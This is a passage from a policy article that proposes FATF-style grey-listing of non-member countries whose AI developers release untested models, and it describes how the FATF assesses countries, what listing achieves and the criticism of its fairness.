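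Certification would work best for hosted services, because a government can forbid its companies to buy access from a developer in an uncertified country. Published weights are harder to control because people can download them from abroad. A ban could stop large cloud companies from offering the model, but not private users from running it. Businesses would also resist a ban. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. CAISI also found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

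Trager's group took the idea partly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has judged outsiders for a quarter of a century.

### How the Financial Action Task Force judges non-members

The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone.

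Experts from other countries assess each jurisdiction, member or not. They compare its laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and judge separately whether the system works in practice. A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF can put it on the "grey list", with an agreed plan of reforms and regular reviews. The FATF can remove the country once assessors have confirmed the changes on site. The "black list", for the most serious cases, contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in 2025.

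Banks do most of the enforcement. They check customers from listed countries more carefully, or drop them, because they fear penalties from their own regulators. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

This pressure leads governments to change their laws. The FATF listed 23 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, and all of them had reformed enough to leave that list by October 2006. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made the financing of terrorism a crime sooner than others did. It is less clear whether money laundering has fallen, because it is hidden and hard to measure. An AI list would have a similar weakness if governments could avoid or leave it by passing testing laws that nobody applied.

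The FATF has faced serious criticism over its fairness. All 23 of those early jurisdictions were non-members, and many were small islands that had no part in writing the rules. The IMF and the World Bank objected to the process, and the FATF stopped adding names in 2002 as a condition of working with them. It has since grey-listed members too, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa.

Powerful countries still seem less likely to be listed. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, a gap that helps money launderers. Its other results were good enough under the criteria to keep it off the FATF's lists. Members suspended Russia in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked them to. Poor countries have often appeared on the lists despite handling little of the world's dirty money.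 In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors.

### An AI list

Suppose a developer in a country outside the agreement releases an open-weight model that completes the 32-step attack in 40 out of 100 attempts. Evaluators can establish this without anyone's help. The council cannot find the country in breach of an agreement it has not joined, but could invite its government to introduce testing before release, and offer a year and some technical help to do so. If nothing changed, the council could list the country. Cloud companies in the parties' territory would then have to test any new model from that country before offering it to customers, much as banks check clients from grey-listed states.

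If ten Network members drew up an AI list for everyone else, it would resemble the FATF's first list. To avoid that, the parties could first assess themselves by the same tests and publish the results. They could also include assessors from outside the agreement and exempt countries with no significant developers.

The pressure would also be weaker than in banking, where almost every country needs foreign banks and those banks feared their regulators. A list might persuade a middle-sized country that hopes to export AI services. But China has a large home market for its models, and the United States supplies many of the models and chips that the parties themselves use. To put pressure on either of these, the two states in the right-hand column that matter most, the parties would have to threaten to give up products they want.
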